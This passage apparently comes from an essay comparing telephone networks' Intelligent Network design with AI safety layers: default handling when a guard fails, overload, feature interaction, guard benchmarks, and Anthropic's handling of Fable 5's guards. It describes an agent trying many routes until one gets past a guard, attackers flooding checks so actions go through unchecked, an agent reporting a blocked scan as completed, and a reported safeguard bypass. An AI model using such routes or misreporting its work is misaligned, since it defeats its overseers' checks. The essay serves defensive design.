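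Shang and colleagues did not test the policy and the guard together. Someone could do so with the existing 535 threat episodes by giving the agent the policy, running the guard on what it proposes, and counting the violations that still get through. About 6 would get through if the errors were independent, and about 30 in the example with hard cases, so even a test of this size could tell the two apart.

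## Planning for failure, overload and conflicting rules

The guards in those tests always returned a verdict, though sometimes the wrong one. A check may also return nothing, because its computer has failed or too many queries have arrived at once. Even a check that applies its rule correctly can produce a bad result when that rule conflicts with another. Telephone companies had to plan for all these problems once part of a call depended on a computer outside the switch.

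### Release or continue

When a mobile switch pauses a call and gets no usable reply from the service control point, it applies the default handling in the subscriber's profile, which is either "release" (end the call) or "continue" (let it go ahead without the service). 3GPP's *Description of CAMEL Subscriber Data* requires a value for every service key, the code that identifies a service. If a service depends on the number dialled, each number condition has its own value. 3GPP also provided separate defaults for text messages and data sessions.

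One subscriber can therefore have several services with different defaults. Continuing doesn't help the employee in Lisbon who dials a four-digit extension, because the switch still has no full number to route to. For a prepaid account, continuing probably means a free call, which costs the company a little money. For a service that bars certain numbers, it lets the forbidden call through. But if every service had "release" as its default, one broken computer in Brussels could stop thousands of travellers from making ordinary calls.

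The default also applies when the control point is working but overloaded. An operator can then throttle the queries, a practice known as call gapping. 3GPP's *CSE related congestion control* allows an operator to suppress all queries or only some, chosen by the number called, the service, or the caller's number together with the service. 3GPP's *Descriptions of information Flows*, which covers calls on operators' internet-based networks, specifies the message that starts the throttling. The message sets how long the throttling lasts and the minimum time between calls that may go through to the control point. It can also specify an announcement that gives a reason to callers whose calls the switch releases.

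Suppose the minimum interval between queries is 500 milliseconds, and 50 calls a second meet the trigger's condition at one switch. The switch sends queries for two of them and applies the default to the other 48. If the service blocks calls to forbidden numbers and its default is "continue", 96 per cent of the calls go out unchecked, even though nothing has broken. Anyone who can flood the control point with calls could cause this deliberately. An assessor should therefore test a check at several times its normal load, as well as with its computer switched off.

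A visited network that does not support CAMEL is easier to plan for. Under 3GPP's *Exceptional procedures or unsuccessful outcome*, the home operator can decide whether to allow roaming there without the service when the subscriber's phone registers, before any call is made. The owner of an AI safety layer could similarly have each harness report which checks it can run, and refuse to start a session if an essential check is missing.

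### A default for each kind of action

A harness needs a default too, and "continue" is easy to choose by accident, since a program that ignores a crashed check will simply carry on. A developer can make the choice deliberately by comparing two costs. Let q be the share of actions that the check would have blocked, H the average harm if one of those goes through, and D the average cost of stopping a permitted action. Continuing is cheaper when

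q × H < (1 − q) × D.

Suppose the check would block one payment in 1,000, a bad payment loses 2,000 dollars, and stopping a good one costs 50 cents. Continuing without the check then costs an average of 2 dollars per payment and stopping costs about 50 cents, so the harness should stop. For reading public web pages, if the block rate and the cost of stopping a good request are the same but the harm is only 10 dollars, continuing costs an average of 1 cent per page and is clearly better than stopping, which still costs about 50 cents.

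The weak point in this calculation is q, because a developer measures it while the check is working, whereas an attacker who has caused the check to fail will use the outage for forbidden actions. If q rises to one in ten during such an attack, continuing costs 1 dollar per web page and stopping costs 45 cents, so even the default for web pages should change from continuing to stopping. The default should therefore be cautious wherever a harm would be expensive, even if that harm is rare in ordinary use.

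Often, an AI agent can also hold an action until the check recovers and do other work in the meantime. The telephone standard lacks this option because a caller is waiting on the line and the switch has to decide within seconds.

| Action waiting for a check | Reasonable default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a public web page | Continue and log it | Later checks can still stop what the agent does next |
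| Editing a file that has a backup | Continue and log it | The user can undo the change |
| Deleting a folder that has no backup | Hold | Nobody can undo it, and it is rarely urgent |
| Paying an invoice | Hold and tell the user | The money may not come back, and most invoices can wait an hour |
| Sending a document outside the company | Hold | Nobody can make the recipient forget it |
| Passing on a smoke alarm's warning | Continue | A delay could cost a life, and the message itself is harmless |
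| Answering a detailed question about a pathogen | Stop, or use a weaker model | The reader keeps the information |

A single default for the whole layer would be wrong for some of these rows. The harness can assign defaults by tool, as 3GPP assigned them by service, but the choice of tool doesn't always show whether an action is urgent. An email tool might send either a private document or an emergency warning. The developer could give emergency warnings their own narrow tool, with fixed recipients and wording, so that they don't share a default with ordinary email.

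### The Council's study of outages

How often a default matters depends on how often the outside computer fails. The FCC asked the Network Reliability Council to study this for the Advanced Intelligent Network (AIN), and a team of engineers from telephone companies and manufacturers spent about a year on it. Because AIN was so new, the team expected to find few recorded outages, and these might not be typical of later ones. The team therefore combined outage reports from January 1994 onwards with a questionnaire for network operators and presentations by outside experts.

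The team sent out 66 surveys and got 19 back. Only three local telephone companies and one long-distance company supplied outage reports, 38 in all.

| Cause | Outages |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 19 |
| Software | 7 |
| Unknown | 8 |
| Other | 4 |

None of the 38 outages met the FCC's threshold for mandatory reporting, which by the end of 1994 was an outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and potentially affected 30,000 customers. Eighteen of them lost calls without bringing down a whole system. No company lost both computers of a pair, or a computer that had no partner, so duplication seems to have worked.

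This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The Council declined to do any statistics on so few events, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 38 outages without knowing how many control points were running and for how long. Even if these were a fair sample, and 7 per cent of all outages were serious, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of finding no serious ones among 38. The companies that kept good records may also have run better networks than those that sent nothing.

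The eight outages with unknown causes are the most worrying part of the data, and six of them lasted more than half an hour. Most of the reports were a single line, and a sample form that the Council printed lists an outage of over ten hours with the cause "Unknown". Technicians lacked tools that could trace a fault across the switch and the control point, and many had little training in how the new services worked.

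Respondents to the questionnaire feared what might happen as traffic grew. Most thought that running a control point without a duplicate carried a high or very high risk. Sixty per cent said their companies always used pairs, and another 20 per cent used a mixture of pairs and single machines. Respondents also worried about services with switch-wide triggers.

Congestion was another concern, because operators could add services at any time, which made the load hard to forecast. Rules for call gapping existed, but manufacturers had not yet built them into all their equipment. The Council recommended testing control points under load and leaving spare capacity for the busiest periods.

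The Council found that there were no standard measures of how well an AIN service was performing, so customers' complaints remained the main sign that something had failed. But call barring can fail without anyone complaining, and so can an AI system's safety check. A developer can detect such failures by having the harness regularly submit a harmless test action that the check should block, and raise an alarm whenever the action gets through.

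### Twelve hours, three minutes and one minute

Bellcore's objective for AIN services allowed 12 hours of downtime per system per year, which the Council considered too lenient. For a switch, Redmond and Wade cite an allowance of two hours in forty years, or 3 minutes a year. If the translation moves to a single control point, a freephone call needs both that machine and the switch, so the service's permitted downtime could rise from 3 minutes a year to just over 12 hours.

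A second control point helps enormously if the two fail independently. A year has 8,760 hours, so each is down for

12 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.00137

of the time. The chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.00137 × 0.00137, or about 0.0000019. Multiplying by the 525,600 minutes in a year gives roughly 1 minute. Two fairly unreliable computers can therefore beat the standard for a switch, provided that either can carry the whole load and takes over at once.

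The calculation fails if one fault can stop both machines. Two control points usually run the same software, so an unusual query that crashes one may crash the other when the switch tries again. A faulty update can also reach both. If shared faults cause a tenth of each machine's 720 minutes of downtime, both are down together for 72 minutes a year, plus a little under a minute when separate faults happen to overlap. To stay within the switch's 3 minutes, shared faults would have to cause less than 0.3 per cent of each machine's downtime. Seven of the 38 reported outages came from software and another eight had no known cause. The reports do not show how many of these could have stopped both machines in a pair, but it would be surprising if shared faults caused less than 0.3 per cent of downtime.

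For an AI system that makes a million tool calls a year, 12 hours of downtime would leave about 1,370 calls unanswered if they were spread evenly. A pair of servers running the same guard would reduce that to about two if the only faults were independent hardware faults. The second server would not protect against a bad update to the guard or a failure of the data centre that houses both servers.

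A copy of a guard also makes the same misjudgements as the original, so it gives no extra protection against deception. To protect against software faults that the guard and its copy share, a developer could keep a simple rule check in reserve. When the guard is down, the harness could use this check to enforce a spending limit and a list of approved recipients, and hold anything that needs a judgement about meaning.

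### Two correct services with a wrong result

Even when every computer was running, services could interfere with one another, a problem telephone engineers called feature interaction. *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993) describes it as a major roadblock to the Intelligent Network's aim of introducing services faster.

One example involves call forwarding and call screening, which blocks calls to listed numbers. Suppose a company blocks calls from its office phones to 555-0123. An employee wants to reach that number anyway, and a friend at 555-0188 agrees to help.

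1. The friend sets their phone to forward every call to 555-0123.
2. The employee dials 555-0188.
3. The screening service compares 555-0188 with its list, finds no match and lets the call proceed.
4. The friend's switch applies the forwarding and sets up a connection to 555-0123.
5. The employee is talking to the barred number.

Both services followed their specifications. The screening service checked the dialled number, but the company cared about where the call ended up. *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony* (Lennox and Schulzrinne, 2000) lists this kind of collusion among its adversarial cases, but the same result can occur if the friend forwards calls for an innocent reason. The company could screen the call again after forwarding, but the forwarding happens in another switch, which may belong to another company.

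Other clashes arise when two services respond to the same event. On a busy line, call waiting would signal the new call and call forwarding would send it elsewhere, so someone who has both needs a rule for which comes first. Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* lists automatic retrying and voicemail as other ways to handle a busy line. Zave also stresses that some interactions are helpful, and that people often disagree about which ones. Most people want an unanswered call to be forwarded to voicemail, for example, which is also an interaction.

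### Old features inside, new services outside

Before the Intelligent Network, engineers could deal with clashes between a switch's features by going through them one at a time. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989) gives the example of automatic callback, which retries a busy number once the line is free. If the busy person has call waiting, a caller can't use automatic callback unless another call is already waiting. Someone who understood both features could work this out in advance and write the rule into the switch.

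The Intelligent Network made it much harder to compare features pair by pair, because operators would later build new services from its capabilities. The switch's manufacturer couldn't compare its features with services that did not yet exist. A switch with 50 features has 1,225 pairs to consider, and each new outside service adds at least 50 more. A Bellcore expert who briefed the Council said that by 1996 many interactions between AIN triggers and features inside the switches were uncatalogued. Operators sometimes had to write different service logic for different manufacturers' switches.

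The features in the switch also had no information about the services outside it. 3GPP's *Interactions with supplementary services* tells designers to assume this for mobile networks, and recommends not giving one subscriber services that conflict. This advice is sensible but does not help when two subscribers' services conflict with each other, as in the forwarding example.

3GPP handled some conflicts by having one side skip some of its checks. A subscriber's profile can include a flag, called TIF-CSI, that applies when the subscriber registers a number to forward calls to. When the flag is set, the subscriber database skips several of its usual checks on that number, including those for prohibited numbers and call barring, so that it doesn't reject a short extension that an outside service would later translate. But if the outside service then fails and its default is "continue", a prohibited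 number may get past both the database and the service.

The Council judged a complete test of switches and control points "difficult or impossible to achieve". The call model allowed so many triggers, messages and ways to control a call that the possible combinations had no practical limit, and testers also had to cover the existing switch features. The Council recommended a standard set of test cases for each type of machine in the network, and a standard simulator for testing whether different companies' machines worked together. It also wanted specifications written in a formal language so that software could generate test cases from them. These methods assumed that the same input would produce the same behaviour, which is reasonable for a switch but not for a learned model.

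### The same conflicts around a learned model

In most AI products, either the model or the guard can stop a request, so the stricter of the two applies. Suppose a hospital runs an assistant for its pharmacists, who need to ask about lethal doses to prevent fatal overdoses. The hospital can edit its guard in a minute to allow these questions, but the model may still refuse to answer because of its training. A system prompt explaining who the users are may help, but no flag reliably switches off one trained refusal the way 3GPP's flag switched off the network's checks.

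A developer could avoid such conflicts by training the model to refuse less and leaving more to the guard. This would carry the same risk as 3GPP's flag, because if the guard failed and its default was "continue", very little would block a harmful request. If a developer relaxes a trained rule because an outside check covers it, that check should default to "stop" when it fails.

An agent that looks for another route after a block resembles the forwarded call, because each step may be allowed even though the steps together produce the forbidden result. The agent can do this alone and try many routes quickly. Suppose a guard misses 8 per cent of forbidden actions, and the agent tries ten different ways to delete a folder. If the guard's errors were independent, the chance of at least one attempt getting through would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent. The errors are probably correlated,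 which would lower the figure, but the guard's miss rate on single actions would still be a poor guide to how well it protects the folder.

Retries also turn a brief failure into an overload. If an agent repeats each unanswered action three times, every action produces four queries, and a check that normally runs at 30 per cent of capacity faces 120 per cent. The harness should therefore return different messages for "this action is forbidden" and "the check is unavailable, so wait". It can also limit retries, and end the session or bring in a person after several blocked attempts at the same thing.

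Guards can also clash with tools. Anthropic's guards on its recent models check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so a user who asks for a summary of a web page may set off a guard without typing anything suspicious. Checking this material closes a route for planted instructions, but somebody could also put alarming text on a page to stop other people's agents from working on it. Because a refusal can cause some harms while protecting against others, the response to a flagged request matters almost as much as the guard's accuracy.

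### Falling back to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with guards that it describes as "intentionally broad". These guards cover offensive cybersecurity, a large part of biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, attempts to copy the model by extracting its reasoning, and a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier AI models. Anthropic expects them to catch legitimate work, and advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research for now on its help page for the two models.

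Anthropic uses a fallback to make these false alarms less disruptive. When a guard flags a request, the system normally reruns it on a less capable Opus model in the same conversation, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the reply shows which model wrote it. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same guard again because the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing the message first.

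The destination depends on the subject and the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar arrangement for the Opus models.

| Model in use | What the guard flags | What normally follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Biology, chemistry and life sciences | Opus 5 gets the request |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 gets the request |
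| Opus 5.5 | Biology with possible dangerous uses | Opus 5 gets the request |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 gets the request |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | The system blocks the request outright |

The second model has its own safety systems and may also block the request. Users can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses when a request is flagged, and they can either edit the request or send it to a weaker model.

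Unlike default handling, fallback happens after the guard has responded, but it helps with the same choice between stopping and continuing. A biology student with a harmless question gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none, so Anthropic can reasonably flag more requests than it could if every flag led to a refusal. Fallback works when the danger comes from the stronger model's additional capabilities. It would not protect the folder, because a deletion by Opus is as permanent as one by Fable.

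Companies that build their own products on these models have to set up the fallback themselves. Without it, the API responds to a blocked request with code 200, which normally means success, and a reason for stopping. A harness that checks only the code could treat the request as completed. An agent might then report that it had scanned a file for security flaws when a guard had stopped the scan. Developers should test this case before release.

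To disrupt coordinated attacks on its guards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that the guards block before the model has written anything. It does this only in categories with the lowest false-alarm rates, including biology. Charging makes repeated probing more expensive, but people whose harmless requests are blocked in those categories also pay.

### A restriction that users could not see

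At launch, one of Fable 5's restrictions worked differently. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that when the system detected certain requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it would make Fable's answers less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Critics found the restriction described in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic discloses safety information.

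Anthropic argued that enforcing the restriction through its safeguards would avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. There is a reasonable case for keeping the restriction hidden, because a visible block helps an attacker find the guard's boundary by rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. If the restriction is hidden, the attacker can't easily tell whether an attempt has worked.

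But an honest user can't tell either. A researcher whose code runs badly might spend days looking for a mistake the system deliberately introduced, or conclude from a weakened answer that a good idea was bad. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

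Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which he thought would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, argued that concentrating such capabilities would slow science.

By 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic had decided to make the restriction visible. A spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the guards. Fable 5 now visibly falls back to an Opus model for frontier AI development, among other areas. This answers the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection, since Anthropic still decides who may use the model for that work.

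Visibility also helps whoever maintains the guard. Anthropic invites users to report harmless requests that its guards have blocked, and uses the reports to narrow the guards. Under the hidden version, users could not have reported the false alarms among those 300 requests in a million, because the responses would have looked like ordinary bad answers. A hidden restriction would deliberately create failures with no visible cause, like the eight outages whose causes the telephone companies could not find.

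## Updating the layer without changing the model

When a guard blocks too many harmless requests, its users would rather not wait for a new model to have it fixed. Telephone companies similarly wanted to add services without waiting for changes to the switch. Redmond and Wade quote a 1988 article that describes IN/1's key objective as adding services quickly "without requiring upgrades to the embedded switching system software".

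### What an operator could change alone

IN/1 let operators change a service's data without installing new software in the switches. For example, an operator could send the airline's calls to a different city by editing one record. Adding a new service was harder, because each one needed its own control point with specially written software and, as Harju and colleagues noted, an update to the switch.

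Later versions of the Intelligent Network gave operators reusable actions and a tool for combining them, called the service creation environment. Redmond and Wade judge that this "partially succeeded". Operators built and launched their own services, but only inside proprietary tools, and nobody knew whether this was much cheaper than buying finished services from the switch manufacturers.

In December 1998, the European standards body ETSI described the practical difficulties in *Feasibility of standardization of aspects of Service Creation Environment (SCE) output*. The creation tool, the management system and the control point came as a package from a single vendor. A service written with one vendor's tool ran only on that vendor's control points, so an operator with two makes of control point needed two tools. Staff entered the triggers into the switches through separate systems, and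 no standard system coordinated the two jobs.

According to Bihain and White, the American operator GTE wanted to write a service once and have it compiled, tested and run automatically on several platforms. But ETSI concluded that a common standard for the output of service-creation tools was not feasible in the short term. The benefits to each party were unclear, and a standard tool might have done less than the vendors' own.

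New services were also limited to the triggers that the switches supported. *AT&T Advanced Services Platform* (1989) describes capabilities that AT&T was still developing for its 5ESS switch so that a control point could direct it. Mobile networks later had the same limit. A 3GPP change request added detection points for calls that reach a mobile switch over a trunk (a circuit from another exchange or a company's own switchboard). Until manufacturers built those detection points into their switches, programming at the control point could not affect such calls.

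An AI safety layer has the same kinds of change, plus one that telephone engineers did not face.

| Change | Telephone example | AI example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A new destination for the airline's calls | Lowering a transfer limit from 500 to 300 dollars | Whoever maintains the records |
| Logic | A new service made from existing actions | A new rule check, or new policy text for a guard | Whoever maintains the layer |
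| Trigger | A new detection point | A new event at which the harness can run a check | The harness's developer |
| Learned judgement | None | Retraining a guard | Whoever can train that guard |

### Testing a service before release

Easy changes also brought risk, because a badly designed service could disrupt others. The Network Reliability Council found in 1996 that 69 per cent of the companies answering its questionnaire, a small sample, had guidelines for developing services. Of those, 64 per cent had a process to make sure staff followed them, which is fewer than half of all the companies that answered.

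The Council recommended a process that one unnamed provider already used. Before building a service, the provider described how the service would interact with existing ones. The design also had to cover what would happen to calls if the service failed. Testing followed in three stages.

1. In a laboratory with real switches and control points, engineers tested the new service against its description. They also ran regression tests, which check that existing services still work after a change.
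2. They tested the whole chain together, including billing and maintenance.
3. They ran a controlled first application in the working telephone network, recorded any failures, and fixed them before continuing the rollout.

After launch, the provider collected data on real use to correct its forecasts.

Most of this carries over to AI. Regression testing needs the biggest adjustment, because a guard that still gets an old test example right may have become worse at a hundred similar ones. A developer therefore has to compare error rates over many cases instead of rechecking a few familiar examples.

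### Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic had to replace a guard in June 2026 under much more pressure than the Council had in mind. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates.

- **9 June.** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.
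- **12 June.** The US government barred foreign nationals from both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.
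- **The next two weeks.** Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new guard against the reported technique.
- **26 June.** The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.
- **30 June.** The government lifted the export controls.
- **1 July.** Fable 5 became available again worldwide.

The new guard blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not describe retraining Fable 5, so this is good evidence that a developer can close a specific gap from outside the model in under three weeks. Retraining and retesting the whole model would probably have taken longer.

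The 99 per cent figure covers one known technique, and somebody may find a variation that works more often. The account also comes from a company that wanted its product back on sale. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If these findings are right, the gap was minor, and the episode is weaker evidence of how quickly Anthropic could close a serious one.

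Developers need a way to decide which gaps justify a rushed update. In a later post, Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for bypasses in cybersecurity. It adds up scores for how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily people can find it. A bypass that gives an attacker nothing new automatically scores 0. Going by Anthropic's description, the bypass that took both models offline would presumably have scored at or near 0. A developer could fix such a gap on its ordinary testing schedule and keep emergency releases for bypasses with the highest scores.

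### Rewriting the biology rules

Fable 5's biology guard had the opposite problem. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, so people asking about their own lab results got a reply from a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, which Anthropic published on 7 August 2026, describes how the company narrowed the guard.

The guard has its own written rules, separate from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. Over several weeks, staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. They then produced new training examples from the rules, retrained the guard and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve either medicine or weapons). In Anthropic's tests, biology conversations switched to a weaker model about 85 per cent less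 often. Some requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the switch.

This is a large improvement for users, but a guard that let more dangerous requests through would also cause fewer fallbacks. Anthropic does not report how many got through before and after the change.

The update also required retraining the guard, because Anthropic's rules affected it only through training. The new text had no effect until retraining was finished, whereas an edited freephone record took effect on the next call.

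### Guards that read their rules each time

Some guards, such as the one Shang and colleagues trained, avoid this delay by receiving the policy as text with every conversation or action. The maintainer edits a sentence of the policy, and the next query uses the new version. That would be close to loading a new service onto a control point, provided the guard applies the text it receives.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested whether guard models follow the written policy by taking conversations that broke a rule and deleting that rule. A guard that follows the text should then pass the conversation. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built for custom policies, did so only 36 per cent of the time. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so 64 per cent of the time, and a version that reasons before answering did so 82 per cent of the time. Reordering the rules alone lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy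 from 81.7 to 74.2 per cent.

If an operator withdraws a rule from such a guard, the guard may therefore keep blocking the same requests. It seems to rely partly on a general notion of what is unsafe that it learned in training, and changing the policy does not change that notion.

Li and colleagues built their own guard, Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), to follow the supplied text more closely without becoming slow. It reasons in ten internal steps that it never writes out, then gives a verdict and lists the broken rules by number. It took about 0.75 seconds per case, while the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B took 8.4 seconds.

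LPG averaged 84.5 per cent accuracy across two sets of policies, scoring 96.9 per cent on one and 72.2 per cent on the harder one. For the harder set, the researchers shuffled and deleted rules in a test called DynaBench. LPG beat DynaGuard-8B on that set by 0.4 points, within the reported margin of error. On a test of web agents' actions that LPG had not trained on, its F1 score was 77.9 per cent, 10 points below that of GPT-4o, a much larger general model that is now old.

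Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare familiar and unfamiliar policies more clearly in *AdaGuard*. Their guard reads a record of an agent's actions and a policy of up to 100 rules. They tested it on their own test set, AdaptiveSafety, and on the original DynaBench. About half the cases in each contain a violation, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

| Guard | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
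|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 4 billion weights | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| AdaGuard, 8 billion weights | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| DynaGuard, 8 billion weights | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 76.1% | 83.1% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did much better on the test that resembled their training. The larger AdaGuard's extra errors on DynaBench were mostly false alarms. These rose from about 3 to 21 per cent of harmless cases, while misses rose from 18 to 25 per cent of violations. A company that chose this guard for its published accuracy could find that it blocked one harmless task in five under the company's own rules. Feng and colleagues advise testing a guard under the policies of the application that will use it, and keeping a person involved in consequential decisions.

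*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest of these tests. It has three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first contains separate rules, and the second adds exceptions and conditions. The third expresses similar rules in a made-up framework with invented terms, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety. A guard succeeds only if it names exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven.

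| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 54.0% | 58.1% | 38.6% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 30.4% | 2.0% |
| In invented terms | 33 | 12.9% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

The scoring understates the general models' accuracy, because one mistake among 33 rules counts as a complete failure. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's scores would correspond to judging about 96 per cent of individual rules correctly in the first two policies and 94 per cent in the third. A guard that only has to block or pass could therefore be much more accurate than the scores in the table. Also, few real policies are as strange as the third.

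The collapse of GPT-OSS-Safeguard is harder to excuse because it is a dedicated guard. When Zhang and colleagues asked it about one rule at a time and supplied the relevant text, its score on the policies with exceptions rose from 2.0 to 42.3 per cent, but it reached only 8.0 per cent on the invented framework. This approach needs a separate query for each rule, so a 29-rule policy takes 29 queries.

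Editing text can therefore replace retraining when a new rule is clear, stands alone and uses ordinary words. Exceptions call for more caution, because Zhang and colleagues found that models often apply an exception when a single phrase seems to match, and miss other facts that rule it out. The August biology update mostly added exceptions, so Anthropic had good reason to retrain the guard and test it again.

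### Different rules for different customers

A guard that reads its rules each time can also use different rules for each customer. Telephone networks routinely did this with triggers assigned to a single line or subscriber.

AI companies have begun to do something similar through verified-access programmes. The company checks who a customer is, then attaches looser rules to that customer's account. Anthropic does this, for example, with Mythos 5 and with its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field access to Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Governments can also request restricted access. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

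The need to update the layer separately from the model is greatest when the same request is routine from one person and dangerous from another. Anthropic classifies penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems, as "high-risk dual use". Fable 5's guards are meant to block this work for everyone until Anthropic can better restrict it to known good actors.

An AI harness could use an account's profile to choose the policy text, the guard or the threshold, much as a mobile switch used a subscriber's profile. But a telephone trigger only had to identify the line, while looser safety rules depend on trusting a person. Anyone who steals a verified biologist's password gets the biologist's rules, and a verified biologist may also have bad intentions. The operator still needs some rules that no profile can switch off, and a way to withdraw a profile quickly.

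Rules can also depend only on facts available to the layer. The June order restricted some users based on nationality, but Anthropic had no reliable record of users' nationalities, so the restriction led to a suspension for all users.

If 40 customers have their own exceptions, a change to a shared rule has to be tested with all 40 policies. A failure may go unnoticed if it affects a customer whose staff rarely complain.

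### What still ties the layer to the model

A maintainer can update most of the layer without changing the model, but a new model may require changes to the layer. A probe is the clearest case, because it works only with the activations of the model it was trained on. Text guards can keep running, but their error rates were measured on an older model's replies and may no longer hold.

New abilities cause a less obvious problem, because people write rules for the dangers they know about. Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, so questions that a weaker model could safely answer became riskier. Anthropic responded by blocking nearly the whole subject first and working out the exceptions afterwards. This frustrated biologists, but the order is sensible when nobody yet knows which requests are dangerous.

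Rules can also go out of date when another company releases a new model. Anthropic wants Fable 5's guards to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. When a competitor releases a model that can find them, the guards should allow those searches, even though neither the rule nor Fable 5 has changed, but a guard trained before the release will keep blocking them.

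A new tool can create a path with no check, like the calls that reached mobile switches over trunks. If a developer gives an agent a tool for placing orders, the transfer limit will not cover it until someone attaches a check. The harness should therefore refuse any tool that has no entry in its rules, so that a forgotten entry leads to a complaint about a blocked tool rather than an unchecked payment.

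### A checklist for releasing an update

The Council's three stages are a good basis for updating an AI safety layer, with some additions for guards that make statistical errors. The checks are also worth repeating when the model or its tools change, even if the layer does not.

1. **Write down the intended change.** List cases whose verdict should change and similar cases whose verdict should not.
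2. **Find out what has to change.** A new limit may need only an edit to a record, but a new kind of action may need a new event in the harness. If a guard learned its rules in training, editing the text will do nothing until someone retrains it.
3. **Test the new rule.** Reword the cases and shuffle the rules. Then delete the new rule and check that the verdicts change back.
4. **Repeat the attack being fixed.** If 300 independent attempts all fail, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below 1 per cent. Include variations, since attackers will try them.
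5. **Run regression tests.** Use old attacks, harmless requests and each customer's own policy. Read the cases on which the old and new versions disagree, because a stable average can hide new errors that cancel out old ones.
6. **Test the whole chain.** Include the current model, the fallback, an overloaded guard and a guard that does not answer.
7. **Score real traffic without acting on the result.** The sample has to be large. If a guard normally flags 0.05 per cent of exchanges, 10,000 exchanges produce about 5 flags, and a doubling to 10 could easily be chance. With 200,000 exchanges, the difference would be between 100 and 200.
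8. **Release it to a small group first.** Decide beforehand how many misses or false alarms will stop the release. Update one of a pair of servers before the other, so that a bad version cannot stop both.
9. **Keep the previous version ready.** Going back to it also reopens the gap that the update closed, so decide in advance whether to block the affected requests in the meantime.
10. **Record the version with every verdict.** When a user reports a wrongly blocked request, the maintainer can then find out which rules and which guard produced the block, and add the case to the next round of regression tests.

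## Deciding who owns the layer

Anthropic makes Fable 5, and it also wrote the rules for the model's guards, trained the guards and decided when to release them. Telephone companies backed the Intelligent Network largely to end a similar arrangement, in which the manufacturer of a switch also decided what services it would offer.

### Centrex and the private exchange

A firm with 300 office phones could buy a private exchange and install it on its premises, or it could rent Centrex, a bundle of services that made the local telephone company's switch behave like a private exchange for that firm. Redmond and Wade point out that the manufacturers who sold private exchanges also had to write the switch software for Centrex. Each improvement to Centrex could therefore lose them a sale.

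The regional Bell companies could not build their own switches, because the 1982 court decree that broke up AT&T barred them from manufacturing telephone equipment, according to the FCC's *Computer III Remand Proceedings* (1990). They could only write the services themselves or try to make manufacturers compete, and they hoped common standards would let them do both.

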